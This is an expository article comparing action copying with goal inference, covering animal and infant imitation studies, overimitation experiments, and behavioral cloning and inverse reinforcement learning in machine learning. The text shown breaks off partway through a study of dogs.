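# Copying a demonstrator's actions versus inferring the demonstrator's goal

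## What it means to copy an action or to infer a goal

People, other animals and some machines learn tasks by watching others do them. The learner can copy the actions it saw, or it can infer their goal and pursue it in its own way. Developmental psychologists call these imitation and emulation. Engineers who train robots and software on recorded human behavior face the same choice and have separate methods for each.

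Suppose someone walks from a gate to a door. The direct route crosses a patch of grass that has a puddle on it today, and the walker goes around on the paving instead. Three people watch, and each has to get from the gate to the door the next morning, when the puddle has dried up.

Suppose a person walks from a gate to a door along a paved detour to avoid a puddle, and three watchers later make the same trip when the puddle is gone. The watcher who copies actions takes the detour, turn for turn. The watcher who copies results noticed only that the person got from the gate to the door, and gets there by any convenient route, most likely straight ahead. The watcher who infers goals has concluded that the person wanted to reach the door with dry shoes, and also goes straight ahead because there is no puddle to avoid. If the puddle returned, the result copier might walk through it, but the goal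 inferrer would not.

Now suppose the walker didn't mind the puddle and was keeping off newly sown grass. The goal inferrer tramples the seedlings, though its reasoning is sensible, since both explanations predict exactly the detour the walker took. The action copier spares the grass without knowing there is any reason to. A single demonstration with the puddle and grass on the same path cannot separate the two explanations, but a second one on a dry day could have.

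### Imitation and two senses of emulation

A demonstration is a performance of a task, live or recorded, from which a learner is supposed to learn. Imitation means reproducing the demonstrator's actions, not only their result. Result emulation means bringing about the same result by any means available. Goal emulation means pursuing the goal the learner attributes to the demonstrator, by whatever means suit the learner's situation.

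Result emulation is easiest to spot when the learner reaches the outcome by a different technique. Goffin cockatoos are not known to use tools in the wild, but a captive male named Figaro had worked out how to fetch things with a splinter of wood. In *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos*, Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues (2014) let six other cockatoos watch Figaro rake a piece of cashew out of a wire-fronted box. Six control birds saw the tool or the nut moved by hidden magnets. All three males who had watched Figaro learned to get the nut out with a stick, but the three females who had watched him and the six controls did not. Instead of raking, the males kept the stick on the floor and flicked the nut out sideways, which the smooth surface and the wide gaps at the bottom of the grid made easy.

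The researchers concluded that result emulation was the most plausible explanation. Three birds is a small sample, though, and the simplest version of that explanation does not easily account for the control birds. They had also seen a stick bring out the nut, and it did not help them. The males apparently needed more from Figaro's demonstration than the sight of the outcome.

Psychologists disagree on whether emulating Figaro would require the males to think that he wanted the nut. *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* (Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues, 2009) describes emulation as learning only about the results of others' actions, a definition that leaves out goals. *Social learning in humans and other animals* (Gariépy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) instead describes both imitators and emulators as modeling the other's goal, with imitators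 also learning the sequence of actions.

Froese and Leavens (2014), in *The direct perception hypothesis*, call the role of goal understanding in emulation controversial and give evidence on each side. Psychologists first proposed that emulation involves no goal understanding, since a learner can work from the visible outcome alone. However, 18-month-old children who watch someone try and fail to do something will go on to complete the act. A failed attempt leaves no outcome to copy, so the children must have got their target from somewhere else. The most obvious source is the demonstrator's intention, although the objects themselves may have suggested what to do with them. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, uses the term "goal emulation" for these more demanding responses, which appear to be guided by intentions or causes that the observer cannot see.

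Copying an action is hard to distinguish from inferring a goal partly because a successful demonstration shows the actions, the goal and the result all at once. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, tried to separate them using a peanut in a tube, which a chimpanzee can float within reach by spitting water into the tube. In one condition the chimpanzees saw the whole performance. In the other they saw a person pour the water from a bottle, which showed them the goal and the result but not the spitting. Some chimpanzees succeeded in each condition, and the two groups did equally well, so those who saw only the bottle had evidently supplied the missing action themselves. Because they saw both the goal and the result, the experiment cannot show which of the two helped them. Tennie and colleagues favour results copying, "possibly spurred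 by goal information".

The word "imitation" has a similar problem. Froese and Leavens explain that some psychologists use it only for copying guided partly by an understanding of the goal, and call copying movements without that understanding "mimicry". By that definition, most machines that copy are mimics. Under the broader definition given above, copying actions is imitation whatever the copier understands. The advantage of the broader definition is that we can apply it before we know what the copier understands.

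### Policies, rewards and the cloning objective

In machine learning, the same distinction is between a policy and a reward function. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state or action according to how good it is. For the walker, it might assign a large positive number to standing at the door and a small negative number to every step in water.

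One can learn the policy directly from the demonstrations, or learn the reward function and work out a policy from that. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field, describe this as the difference between "how" an expert solves a task and "why" the expert behaves that way. (The vocabulary has a trap in it. Engineers use "imitation learning" for both approaches, including the one that a psychologist would call emulation.)

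Learning the policy directly is called behavioral cloning. It is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to example inputs and their correct outputs. Here the input is the situation and the output is what the demonstrator did in it. Given $N$ recorded pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, training looks for the parameters that make the demonstrator's actions most probable:

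$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is one and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The sum therefore drops steeply if the policy assigns a probability near zero to an action the demonstrator took.

Suppose the recordings cover ten mornings with a puddle, and the walker went round it on nine and straight through on one. If $p$ is the policy's probability of going round, training maximizes $9 \log p + \log(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.9$, the same frequency as in the recordings. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, engineers often minimize the squared error between the predicted and recorded actions instead. This is equivalent to maximizing the log probability of the recorded actions if the policy's actions follow a normal distribution around its prediction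 with fixed variance.

This objective doesn't represent water, grass or doors as things to seek or avoid, and it sums only over situations in the recordings. If every recorded morning had a puddle, the objective doesn't constrain what the policy does on a dry one, and its behavior there depends on how the model extends the pattern. If the recordings include dry mornings, cloning will handle those correctly too, still without estimating why the walker does one thing or the other. A cloned policy can therefore adapt, but how much depends on how varied the demonstrations are.

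Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function under which the demonstrator's behavior makes sense, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse method produces a set of numbers for how much the walker dislikes water, grass and extra distance, and the learner then has to plan its own route. Inverse planning uses Bayesian inference to estimate the goal, based on how probable the observed steps would be if the walker were planning for each possible goal.

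In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that must cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it can fail at intersections the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning could instead infer a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies on streets where no expert has driven.

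### What each method requires

Behavioral cloning needs pairs of situations and actions, and a model flexible enough to fit them. Goal inference starts from the demonstrator's behavior too, but it also needs the following:

- **A model of the world**, or at least a simulator in which to try things out. The detour is evidence about puddles only for a learner who knows that the direct way leads through one.
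- **A set of candidate goals**, or a list of the features on which the reward may depend. If grass is not on the list, no number of demonstrations will put it there.
- **An assumption about how the demonstrator chooses.** If the walker wanders at random, the detour means nothing. If the walker never errs, one step in the wrong direction is enough to rule a goal out. A common compromise is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an agent picks better actions exponentially more often than worse ones, with a parameter for how reliably it does so.

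In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) describes a robot that watches another robot move and has an internal simulation of the world. For each goal that might explain the movement, the observing robot simulates the actions that would achieve that goal and compares them with the actions it saw. Winfield calls copying actions relatively straightforward and inferring goals from them a difficult research problem.

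The comparison also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate goal requires solving a separate planning problem. Gammelli and colleagues describe most inverse reinforcement learning as a loop that adjusts the estimated reward, finds the best policy under it, and repeats until the estimates settle. A cloning program doesn't have to solve the task to learn from demonstrations. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, go further and call this kind of goal inference intractable in many settings.

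*Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (Wu, Vélez and Cushman, 2022) describes human learning from others as a range of computations, in which more flexible methods require more computation. Copying a demonstrator's actions takes the least, and inferring the beliefs and rewards behind them takes the most. The same trade-off holds for machines. A copied policy takes little computation and suits the circumstances that produced it. An inferred goal can also be applied in new circumstances, but it can be wrong, because more than one reward function usually fits the same behavior. A machine that infers the wrong goal will carry that mistake into new circumstances.

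There are ways to reduce the trade-off. Keßler and colleagues simulated learners searching a small maze for rewards, with an expert present for the first ten rounds and absent for the next ten. One type of learner favored whichever step brought it closest to the expert, without inferring what the expert wanted. Some of these followers also built a map of which moves led where and used it to plan, while others only stored a value for each move.

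When the expert disappeared, the followers without a map did worse than similar learners that had never had an expert. The followers with a map kept improving, recovered after the experimenters swapped two of the rewards, and still benefited from having learned from an expert when they started from new positions. Following the expert had taken them through the useful parts of the maze, and they learned the layout on the way. However, these simulated learners collected rewards themselves and could find out directly what was worth reaching, whereas behavioral cloning alone gives a policy no such feedback.

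"New circumstances" can mean different things, and a learner that copes with one change may fail at another. The starting state can change, as it did in the maze, so that the learner begins somewhere the demonstrator never stood. Obstacles can appear or vanish, like the puddle. The learner's body can differ from the demonstrator's. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a robot may be unable to perform a human expert's movements, and that even if it can, the best policy for the expert may not be the best for the robot. The available tools can also differ, as they did for the chimpanzees who watched a person pour water from a bottle but had to use their mouths instead.

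## The lamp switched on with the forehead: whether infants copy selectively

A demonstrator may have her hands full while the learner's are free, which is a smaller difference in circumstances than a new maze or a different body. Developmental psychologists have run a long series of experiments on this difference. An adult bends over a lamp and switches it on by pressing it with her forehead, and then an infant gets a turn. The infant can do the same or press the lamp with a hand, which is easier. Infants hardly ever touch a lamp with their foreheads unprompted, so one who does so after watching the adult has almost certainly copied her.

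### Copying an odd movement and finishing a failed one

*Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay* (Meltzoff, 1988) introduced the task as a test of memory. Twelve 14-month-olds watched an experimenter lean forward from the waist and touch the top of a box with his forehead, which lit a panel. He did this three times in 20 seconds and also performed actions on five other toys, keeping everything out of the infants' reach. When the infants were given the toys a week later, 8 of the 12 touched the panel with their foreheads, compared with none of 24 control infants. Half of the controls had watched the experimenter hold the sides of the box while he lit the panel with a foot switch, so they had seen the panel light up but not the forehead touch.

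The infants had clearly remembered and reproduced a new action, but it is harder to tell what they thought the action was for. Meltzoff had disconnected the light for the second session, and he did not report whether the infants also used their hands. An infant who pressed the panel by hand and saw nothing happen would have had a good reason to try the head next. However, the average head touch came about three seconds after first contact with the box, which left little time to try a hand first.

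As mentioned earlier, 18-month-olds complete acts they have only seen an adult try and fail to do. Meltzoff (1995) reported this finding in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*. One group of ten children saw an adult use five toys successfully, for example by pulling a dumbbell apart or hanging a loop on a prong. Another ten saw the adult fail three times with each toy. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the loop dropped beside the prong, and he showed no disappointment. Two control groups either saw no demonstration or saw the adult handle the toys for the same length of time without any visible aim.

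The children who had seen only failures completed the act in 80% of trials, against 76% for those who had seen successes and 20 to 24% for the controls. The first two groups also took about the same time to do it. A child who copied the movements would have let their hand slip too. The controls' low rate shows that children did not often find the right action from the toys alone.

The slipping movement itself may have prompted the children to pull the dumbbell apart, without any thought about what the adult wanted. To check, Meltzoff built a device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled and slid off the end, much as the adult's fingers had. Of the children who saw a person fail, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the device fail, so the movement alone was not enough. But no group saw the device succeed, so it is unclear whether the children saw no goal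 in the device's movements or don't follow a machine's lead at all.

In the control group that saw the adult handle the objects aimlessly, nine of the ten children copied at least one of his pointless movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inward. Only two of the 30 children in the other groups did. Eighteen-month-olds went beyond the adult's movements when they could see what he was trying to do, but copied the movements when they could not.

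### The argument from free hands

If infants can work out goals, it is odd that Meltzoff's 14-month-olds used their heads to light the panel. Lighting it was presumably the goal, and a hand would have worked. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király proposed that infants of this age copy a new method only if it seems the most rational one available. They thought Meltzoff's infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free.

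In an experiment published in 2002, an adult lit a lamp with her forehead in front of 27 infants aged 14 months. For 13 of them, she had a blanket loosely around her shoulders and her hands on the table. For the other 14, she pretended to be cold and held the blanket shut around herself with both hands. When the infants got the lamp a week later, 69% of those who had seen her with her hands free used their heads to light it, compared with 21% of those who had seen her with her hands occupied. All the infants also pressed the lamp by hand.

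The explanation rests on an assumption that Gergely and the psychologist Gergely Csibra call the principle of rational action: people reach their goals by the most efficient means their situation allows. A learner who assumes this and knows any two of the goal, the action and the constraints can infer the third. An adult whose hands are occupied has to light the lamp with her head, but the infant's hands are free, so the infant can use them instead. If the adult's hands were also free, she could have used them, so the infant infers that using the head must have some advantage the infant has not noticed and is worth trying.

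An adult's full hands can explain why she used her head, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose an infant initially thinks there is a 10% chance that using the head has a hidden advantage. Suppose also that an adult uses her head 90% of the time if there is such an advantage or if her hands are full, and 5% of the time otherwise. When an adult with free hands uses her head, the chance of a hidden advantage rises to $0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045)$, or about 67%. When her hands are full, it stays at $0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81)$, or 10%. The proposal is only that infants respond as if they had done this arithmetic.

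On this account, infants copy the movement *because* the goal they inferred doesn't explain what the adult did. Copying then results from goal inference, whereas the previous section treated the two as alternatives.

Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, found a similar pattern without a lamp or a blanket. An adult made a toy dog walk up to a house and jump in through the chimney. The door was locked for half of the 32 infants and open for the other half, but it was always open when the infants took their turn. Among those who had seen the adult ignore an open door, 81% used the chimney at least once, compared with 44% of those who had seen her find it locked.

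Most of that difference came from the second of two trials; the groups did not differ significantly in the first. The locked-door group also saw the door go from closed to open just before their turn, which may have drawn their attention to it. The result still matters for what follows because the adult sat the same way and wore the same things in both conditions.

### A distracting blanket

In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig suggested that infants had stared at the blanket because an adult wrapped up to the neck looked strange, and so had taken in less of what she did with her head. They repeated the two original conditions with 14-month-olds, but handed over the lamp at once instead of after a week, and got similar results. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands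 were free, and four of 14 did when her hands were occupied.

They then added a condition in which the adult wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up. She played with the infant while wrapped up, kicking a ball instead of throwing it, and was still holding the blanket when she lit the lamp. If infants reason about constraints, they should have copied her rarely, since they had five minutes to see that she couldn't use her hands. If the blanket distracts them, they should have got used to it and copied her often. Eleven of 15 infants (73%) copied her, about the same rate as when her hands were free.

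In another new condition, the adult's hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table. Eight of 15 infants copied her, compared with 10 of 14 without the faces. Neither this difference nor the difference from the occupied-hands group was statistically significant.

The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012) announced that imitation "dropped considerably" when the smileys were on the table, a stronger claim than the numbers support. The case against rational imitation depends on the test with the familiar blanket. It is a good test because the two explanations predict opposite results, but it included only 15 infants. A defender of rational imitation might also reply that the adult had made a game of not using her hands by playing that way for five minutes, and that the infants were joining in.

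### What the infant's own body can do

Markus Paulus and colleagues had offered another explanation in 2011. They noticed that infants who touch the lamp with their heads always put their hands on the table beside it to keep their balance. The adult with free hands had hers on the table too, while the adult in the blanket did not. People's motor systems respond more strongly when they watch an action they can perform themselves, an effect called motor resonance. Paulus (2012) argues in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?* that the adult with free hands produced more motor resonance in the infants, which made her action easier to copy, so they could copy it without considering her reasons.

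Paulus and colleagues tested this by separating free hands from hands on the table. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, describe the new conditions:

- The adult held a ball in each hand and rested them on the table, so that her hands were occupied but placed like an infant's.
- The adult raised her empty hands in the air.
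- A large button held the blanket shut, and the adult's hands hung free underneath it.

Two results fit motor resonance. Infants copied the head touch most often in the original free-hands condition and in the condition with the balls. The difference between conditions disappeared when, in a further experiment, the researchers mounted the lamp so that infants could lean towards it without supporting themselves on the table.

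Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied to a related set of experiments by the same group. They pointed out that the buttoned blanket hid the adult's hands and that infants may not know what a button does, so the adult could have looked the same to them as an adult holding the blanket shut. In two conditions, the experimenters had also switched the lamp off before giving it to the infants. The infants may have pressed it by hand, concluded that it was broken and lost interest.

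These objections to the button are fair, but they do not apply to the balls, where the adult's hands were plainly occupied and infants copied her anyway. Beisert and colleagues' explanation is that the adult had first played with the balls and then stopped, so the infants were used to them and could attend to her head. Their own experiment is also hard for motor resonance to explain, because the adult in the familiar blanket did not have her hands on the table and most infants copied her. The dog and the chimney are hard to explain by posture too.

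Paulus's second objection is that rational imitation requires abilities that one-year-olds don't have. The infant must know what the adult is able to do, but two-and-a-half-year-olds in one experiment had difficulty choosing a helper who could do a particular job, such as a tall person to reach a high cupboard. The infant must also be able to relate the adult's body parts to its own, but 20-month-olds asked to put stickers on themselves where they had seen them on someone else got only about 20% right. Finally, the infant must consider what the adult could have done instead. Three- and four-year-olds who watched a ball roll down a forked tube were right only 66% of the time about whether it could have gone anywhere else, when guessing would give 50%.

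How much this proves depends on whether the lamp task requires the same abilities as these tests of older children. The tests call for deliberate choices or answers to questions, and an infant might be sensitive to whether an adult's hands are full without being able to pass any of them. The stickers are the weakest of the three examples, because a 14-month-old who sees an adult touch a lamp with their forehead and then does the same has somehow matched the adult's body to its own. Paulus would answer that this matching is automatic and doesn't help an infant reason about which body part is more efficient.

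### Demonstrations as lessons

Two of the original experimenters also came to think that efficiency could not be the whole explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely concede that the 2002 account was in effect unfalsifiable, because it counted both copying and not copying as signs of rationality. That is a little harsh, since the account did predict which group would copy more, and the experiment with the familiar blanket tested that prediction. But the account did not explain why infants in the free-hands group used their heads at all. They had usually pressed the lamp by hand first and seen it light up, so they already had an efficient way to reach the goal.

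Király and colleagues explain this with the theory of natural pedagogy. When an adult makes eye contact with an infant and speaks in the tone people use with babies, the infant takes what follows as a lesson and expects to learn something relevant, even if the reason for it isn't apparent. From the adult with occupied hands, the infant learns that the lamp lights up when touched. The blanket is enough to explain why she used her head. From the adult with free hands, the infant also learns that one is supposed to touch this lamp with one's head. The infant then pursues both aims, first touching the lamp in the easiest way and then with the head.

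This makes the odd movement part of the goal the infant infers, so copying it counts as goal emulation in the previous section's terms. Many human customs work like this. Someone who only wants to get food into their mouth has little use for a fork, but using the fork is part of what adults are trying to teach a child.

The theory predicts that infants will copy the head touch only if the adult addresses them. Király and colleagues showed 14-month-olds an adult who performed the action either while communicating with them or without doing so, and only the first group reproduced it. When the adult communicated, 65% of infants used their heads after seeing the adult's hands free, and 24% did after seeing them occupied. In a second experiment, infants copied such actions only when they could interpret them as a means to some outcome. Neither distraction nor motor resonance obviously explains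 why being addressed should matter so much, unless it makes infants pay closer attention.

### A replication without the difference

Not every study has found a difference between free and occupied hands. Heimann and colleagues tested 63 children in Sweden, 30 in a laboratory after a delay of about half an hour and 33 at home or at day care after ten minutes. Many of the children copied the head touch, but it made no difference whether the adult's hands were free or occupied.

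| Experiment | Average age | Used head after free hands | Used head after occupied hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002 | 14 months | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 14 months | 71% | 29% |
| Király and colleagues, communicative version | 14 months | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues, both groups | 13 and 17 months | 46% | 46% |

The Swedish adult did not shiver or say that she was cold, so the children may not have understood why she was holding the blanket. Heimann and colleagues suggest that such cues could be essential, but also mention a 2009 experiment in which 12-month-olds copied selectively without spoken cues. Those infants did so only when the adult's hands were tied to the table, not when the adult was just holding a blanket. Some of the Swedish children were also older than those in the other experiments.

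The two percentages were identical, but with so few children, a rough calculation puts the margin of error on the difference between them at about 25 percentage points either way. Under the Swedish conditions, that rules out a gap as large as the 48 points found in 2002, but not one half that size. The 2002 figure was itself uncertain by about 33 points either way, so the true effect could be much smaller than 48 points.

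The lack of a difference in this experiment is also a problem for the critics, because all their rival accounts were built to explain one. If the blanket distracts infants, it should have distracted these ones, and an adult with her hands under it should have produced less motor resonance.

### Who is giving the lesson

Altınok, Király and Gergely, in *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members*, left out the blanket. They reasoned that infants who treat a demonstration as a lesson in how people do things should care whether the teacher belongs to their own group. A woman told Hungarian 18-month-olds a story in either Hungarian or Turkish. Then, without speaking and with her hands resting on the table, she lit the lamp with her forehead. She pushed the lamp over to the infant and left the room.

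Thirteen of the 16 infants (81%) who had heard Hungarian used their heads on the lamp. Only four of the 16 (25%) who had heard Turkish did, which is close to the two in 16 among infants who saw no demonstration. The original efficiency argument doesn't predict this difference, because both women had free hands and neither used them. Motor resonance doesn't predict it either, since the women's hands were in the same place. The infants had watched both women equally closely, so distraction is unlikely to explain the difference.

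The infants who had heard Turkish apparently learned that the lamp could be lit but didn't adopt the demonstrator's method. Thirteen of them lit the lamp, compared with 15 in the Hungarian group and eight of those who had seen no demonstration, although with groups this small the difference between 13 and eight could be chance.

One reason for caution is that a different woman told the story in each language, so the infants may have responded to the person rather than the language. They may also copy more readily from someone who seems familiar, without thinking they are being taught. An earlier experiment by Howard and colleagues, with 19-month-olds and live demonstrators, found no effect of language. In that experiment, however, a second adult who spoke the infants' language stayed in the room and encouraged them to try the toys. Altınok and colleagues think her presence may have prompted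 the infants to copy whatever they had seen.

The evidence that infants infer goals does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. The 1995 experiments with failed attempts are better evidence of goal inference than the lamp experiments, but they tested 18-month-olds, and Schwier and colleagues report that 12-month-olds did not complete such acts when other researchers tried the same test. The lamp experiments test a more demanding inference, from the adult's situation to her reasons for choosing one method over another. Infants sometimes copy as if they had made this inference, but the original contrast between free and occupied hands is too fragile, and has too many other explanations, to show that they make it.

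The lamp results do show that some infants copy an action even after reaching the goal another way. In the Hungarian group, nine of the 16 infants lit the lamp by hand, saw that it worked, and then touched it with their foreheads. The woman had already left the room, so they were not doing it to please her. Older children go further and copy steps that visibly contribute nothing, which psychologists call overimitation.

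## The puzzle box: why children copy useless steps

Researchers usually study overimitation with a puzzle box that has a reward inside. An adult opens the box in several steps, some of them unnecessary, and then the learner gets a turn. Horner and Whiten (2005) gave the first systematic report of overimitation in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. They wanted to know whether learners copy more when they cannot see why the steps of a procedure work, a condition called causal opacity.

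### An opaque box and a clear one

The box had one hole in the top and another in the front. A demonstrator hit the bolt covering the top hole, pushed or dragged it aside, and poked a metal rod into the hole, where it struck a barrier. She then opened a door over the front hole, put the rod in and drew out the reward. Only the steps at the front were necessary. The box came in an opaque version and a clear one, which let a learner see the barrier stop the rod. In both versions, a black tube hid the reward so that learners couldn't simply aim for it.

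The learners were twelve chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda, who worked for food, and sixteen children aged three and four in Scotland, who worked for stickers. Each learner watched three demonstrations with one box before the first try and one more before each of the next two tries, then did the same with the other box. Half started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. The table shows the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

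| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees who started with the opaque box often copied the useless step, but almost stopped once they could see inside. Those who started with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole and kept ignoring it when the box was opaque, presumably because they had already learned how the box worked.

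Seeing inside made no such difference to the children. In a pilot study, other children had told the experimenter that the game was about copying her, so this time she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room. They still copied her, and typically put the bolt and door back before calling her in.

Each row of the table covers only six chimpanzees or eight children, but the difference between the species is large. It is less certain that the children knew the top hole was useless. Horner and Whiten gave the chimpanzees two more tests, in which the animals chose between rakes. The chimpanzees usually picked a rake that would touch the food and avoided one with a clear barrier in its way. The children did not take these tests, and Horner and Whiten relied on earlier research about what children that age understand.

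### Bonobos and useless gestures

Clay and Tennie, in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, object that the chimpanzees already knew how to use sticks. Both the chimpanzees and the children may have copied where the rod went without copying the demonstrator's movements. Clay and Tennie therefore replaced the useless steps with hand gestures. A demonstrator either rubbed the lid of a small wooden box with the back of her hand and rotated her wrist in the air, or traced a cross on the lid and ran a finger around the groove. She then opened the box and took out a reward.

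Researchers recruited 77 children aged three to five at a science museum in Birmingham, and 46 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Of the 53 children who saw gestures, 42 copied at least one. None of the bonobos did, and neither did any of the 19 children who saw the demonstrator open the box without gesturing.

Clay and Tennie gave the learners a replica box that didn't open, so that the learners would run out of ordinary methods and perhaps try the gestures. This meant the children had a practical reason to copy, so the result doesn't show that they thought the gestures were useless. The bonobos had the same reason and still didn't copy. But both species watched a human, and bonobos might pay more attention to another bonobo.

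### Mistaking a useless step for a necessary one

Children may copy useless steps because they think the steps are necessary. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, propose that a child who watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically treats each deliberate action as necessary, even when the child can see that it isn't. This would usually be a good way to learn about tools and machines, but it fails when an adult deliberately does something pointless, as the experimenters do in these studies.

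Lyons and colleagues first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An adult took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, for example by tapping a jar with a feather and then unscrewing the lid. He asked each child which of his actions had been necessary, and praised them for picking out the "silly" ones. Immediately afterwards, he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again with a useless step. He then told the child to get the turtle out in any way they liked, and left the room.

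The children performed the useless step far more often than a group of 62 who had the same training but never saw the adult open the objects. The odds of using the useless part were between 5 and 147 times as high after a demonstration, depending on the object. Children who did best in the training copied just as much as the others.

The experimenters then tried to stop the copying. They told the children that the study was over, and the adult, in a hurry, asked each child to check that the turtles were back in place for the next participant. Copying did not fall significantly on two of the three objects. On the third it fell, but was still four times as common as among children who had seen no demonstration. In another experiment, the adult warned 29 children that he might do something silly and told them to leave it out. These children copied about as much as unwarned children, although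 a moderate effect could go undetected in a group that small.

Persistence alone doesn't show that children hold a mistaken belief, since they may just enjoy copying. Lyons and colleagues tested this with an object in two halves. The adult performed a useless action on one half and took the turtle out of the other. Many children copied the useless action when a connector joined the halves, but when the halves stood apart, they performed it no more than children who had seen no demonstration. Pushing one object can't mechanically affect another that isn't in contact with it, and even young infants are surprised when it seems to. The connector should therefore matter to a child who copies in order to get the turtle, but not to one who copies for fun. The comparison involved only 29 children, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

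The choice of tools also seems to affect how much children copy. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports that children copied less when the adult used one tool for the useless step and another for the useful one. After seeing a stick fetch a reward, children may think everything else the adult did with it was useful too.

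A mistaken belief of this kind can also come from sensible reasoning. Suppose a child thinks there is a 20% chance that a step is necessary. A knowledgeable teacher always includes a necessary step, and includes a useless one only 10% of the time. After the teacher performs the step, the chance that it is necessary rises to $0.2/(0.2+0.08)$, or about 71%. If the adult is only fiddling with the box, and includes useless steps half the time, the chance rises to 33%. If the look of the box made the step seem only 1% likely to be necessary, even the teacher's demonstration would raise that to only 9%. The numbers are made up, but a learner could combine what the adult seems to intend with what the object looks like in this way.

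In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025) compared learners with Bayesian models of this sort. They showed 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys two actions followed by a reward, and varied both how plausible the causal connection was and what the demonstrator seemed to intend. Both species' copying depended on plausibility and on whether the demonstrator communicated with them. The researchers suggest that only children may take communication as a sign that someone is teaching them. If so, this partly explains why children copy more than monkeys after the same demonstration.

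However, children also copy steps they have good reason to think are useless. *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes experiments in which children copied useless actions at high rates even though the adult performed them after getting the reward. In another experiment, five-year-olds learned a series of useless steps from a friendly adult and then saw a second adult succeed without them. The children kept performing the useless steps, even when alone, if the second adult had ignored them, but switched to the shorter method if the second adult had spoken to them.

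Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects that needed little working out and found that copying of useless steps increased between the ages of five and eight. If children copied mainly because they were confused about causes, copying should have decreased with age. Children who copied an action were also more likely to call it silly afterwards.

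### Following a rule or matching a person

A child may instead think that the useless step is part of how everyone should do the task, and that leaving it out is a mistake (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018). The best evidence is that children often protest when a puppet skips the step, sometimes even after the puppet has succeeded. A child who believed only that the step was mechanically necessary would have little reason to protest once the puppet had the reward. Children also protest more if the adult presented the sequence as a conventional activity.

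Children also weigh the supposed rule against other rules. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which performing the useless step made the experimenter lose a valuable item. Children then performed the step less often, and their criticism of the puppet changed accordingly.

Another possibility is that children copy to get along with the adult or to be like them. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank, which Hoehl and colleagues also describe, children watched one adult open a box with useless steps and another open it without them. One of the adults then left. Children performed the useless steps if the adult who had used them stayed, and skipped them if that adult had left. If they had taken the steps to be a rule for everyone, they should have performed them whichever adult stayed, and they had already seen that the box could be opened without them.

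Copying a stranger is harder to explain in this way. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As visitors approached, a researcher posing as another visitor opened it using both useful and useless steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all the useless steps, although they did not know they were in an experiment and nobody had pressured them. They may have wanted to do what visitors do, or they may have been unsure how the exhibit worked.

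Timing can help distinguish a social motive from a mistaken belief, because someone who already has the reward can't be copying in order to get it. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, used this idea with 81 pet dogs. Each owner got down on all fours and stepped into an open box, pushed the lid off a bucket to show the dog a ball, and stepped into the box again. Before watching, 25 of the dogs had practiced stepping into boxes and opening the bucket, so they could have learned that only the bucket gave them a ball. Another 28 watched without having practiced, and the other 28 had neither practice nor demonstrations.

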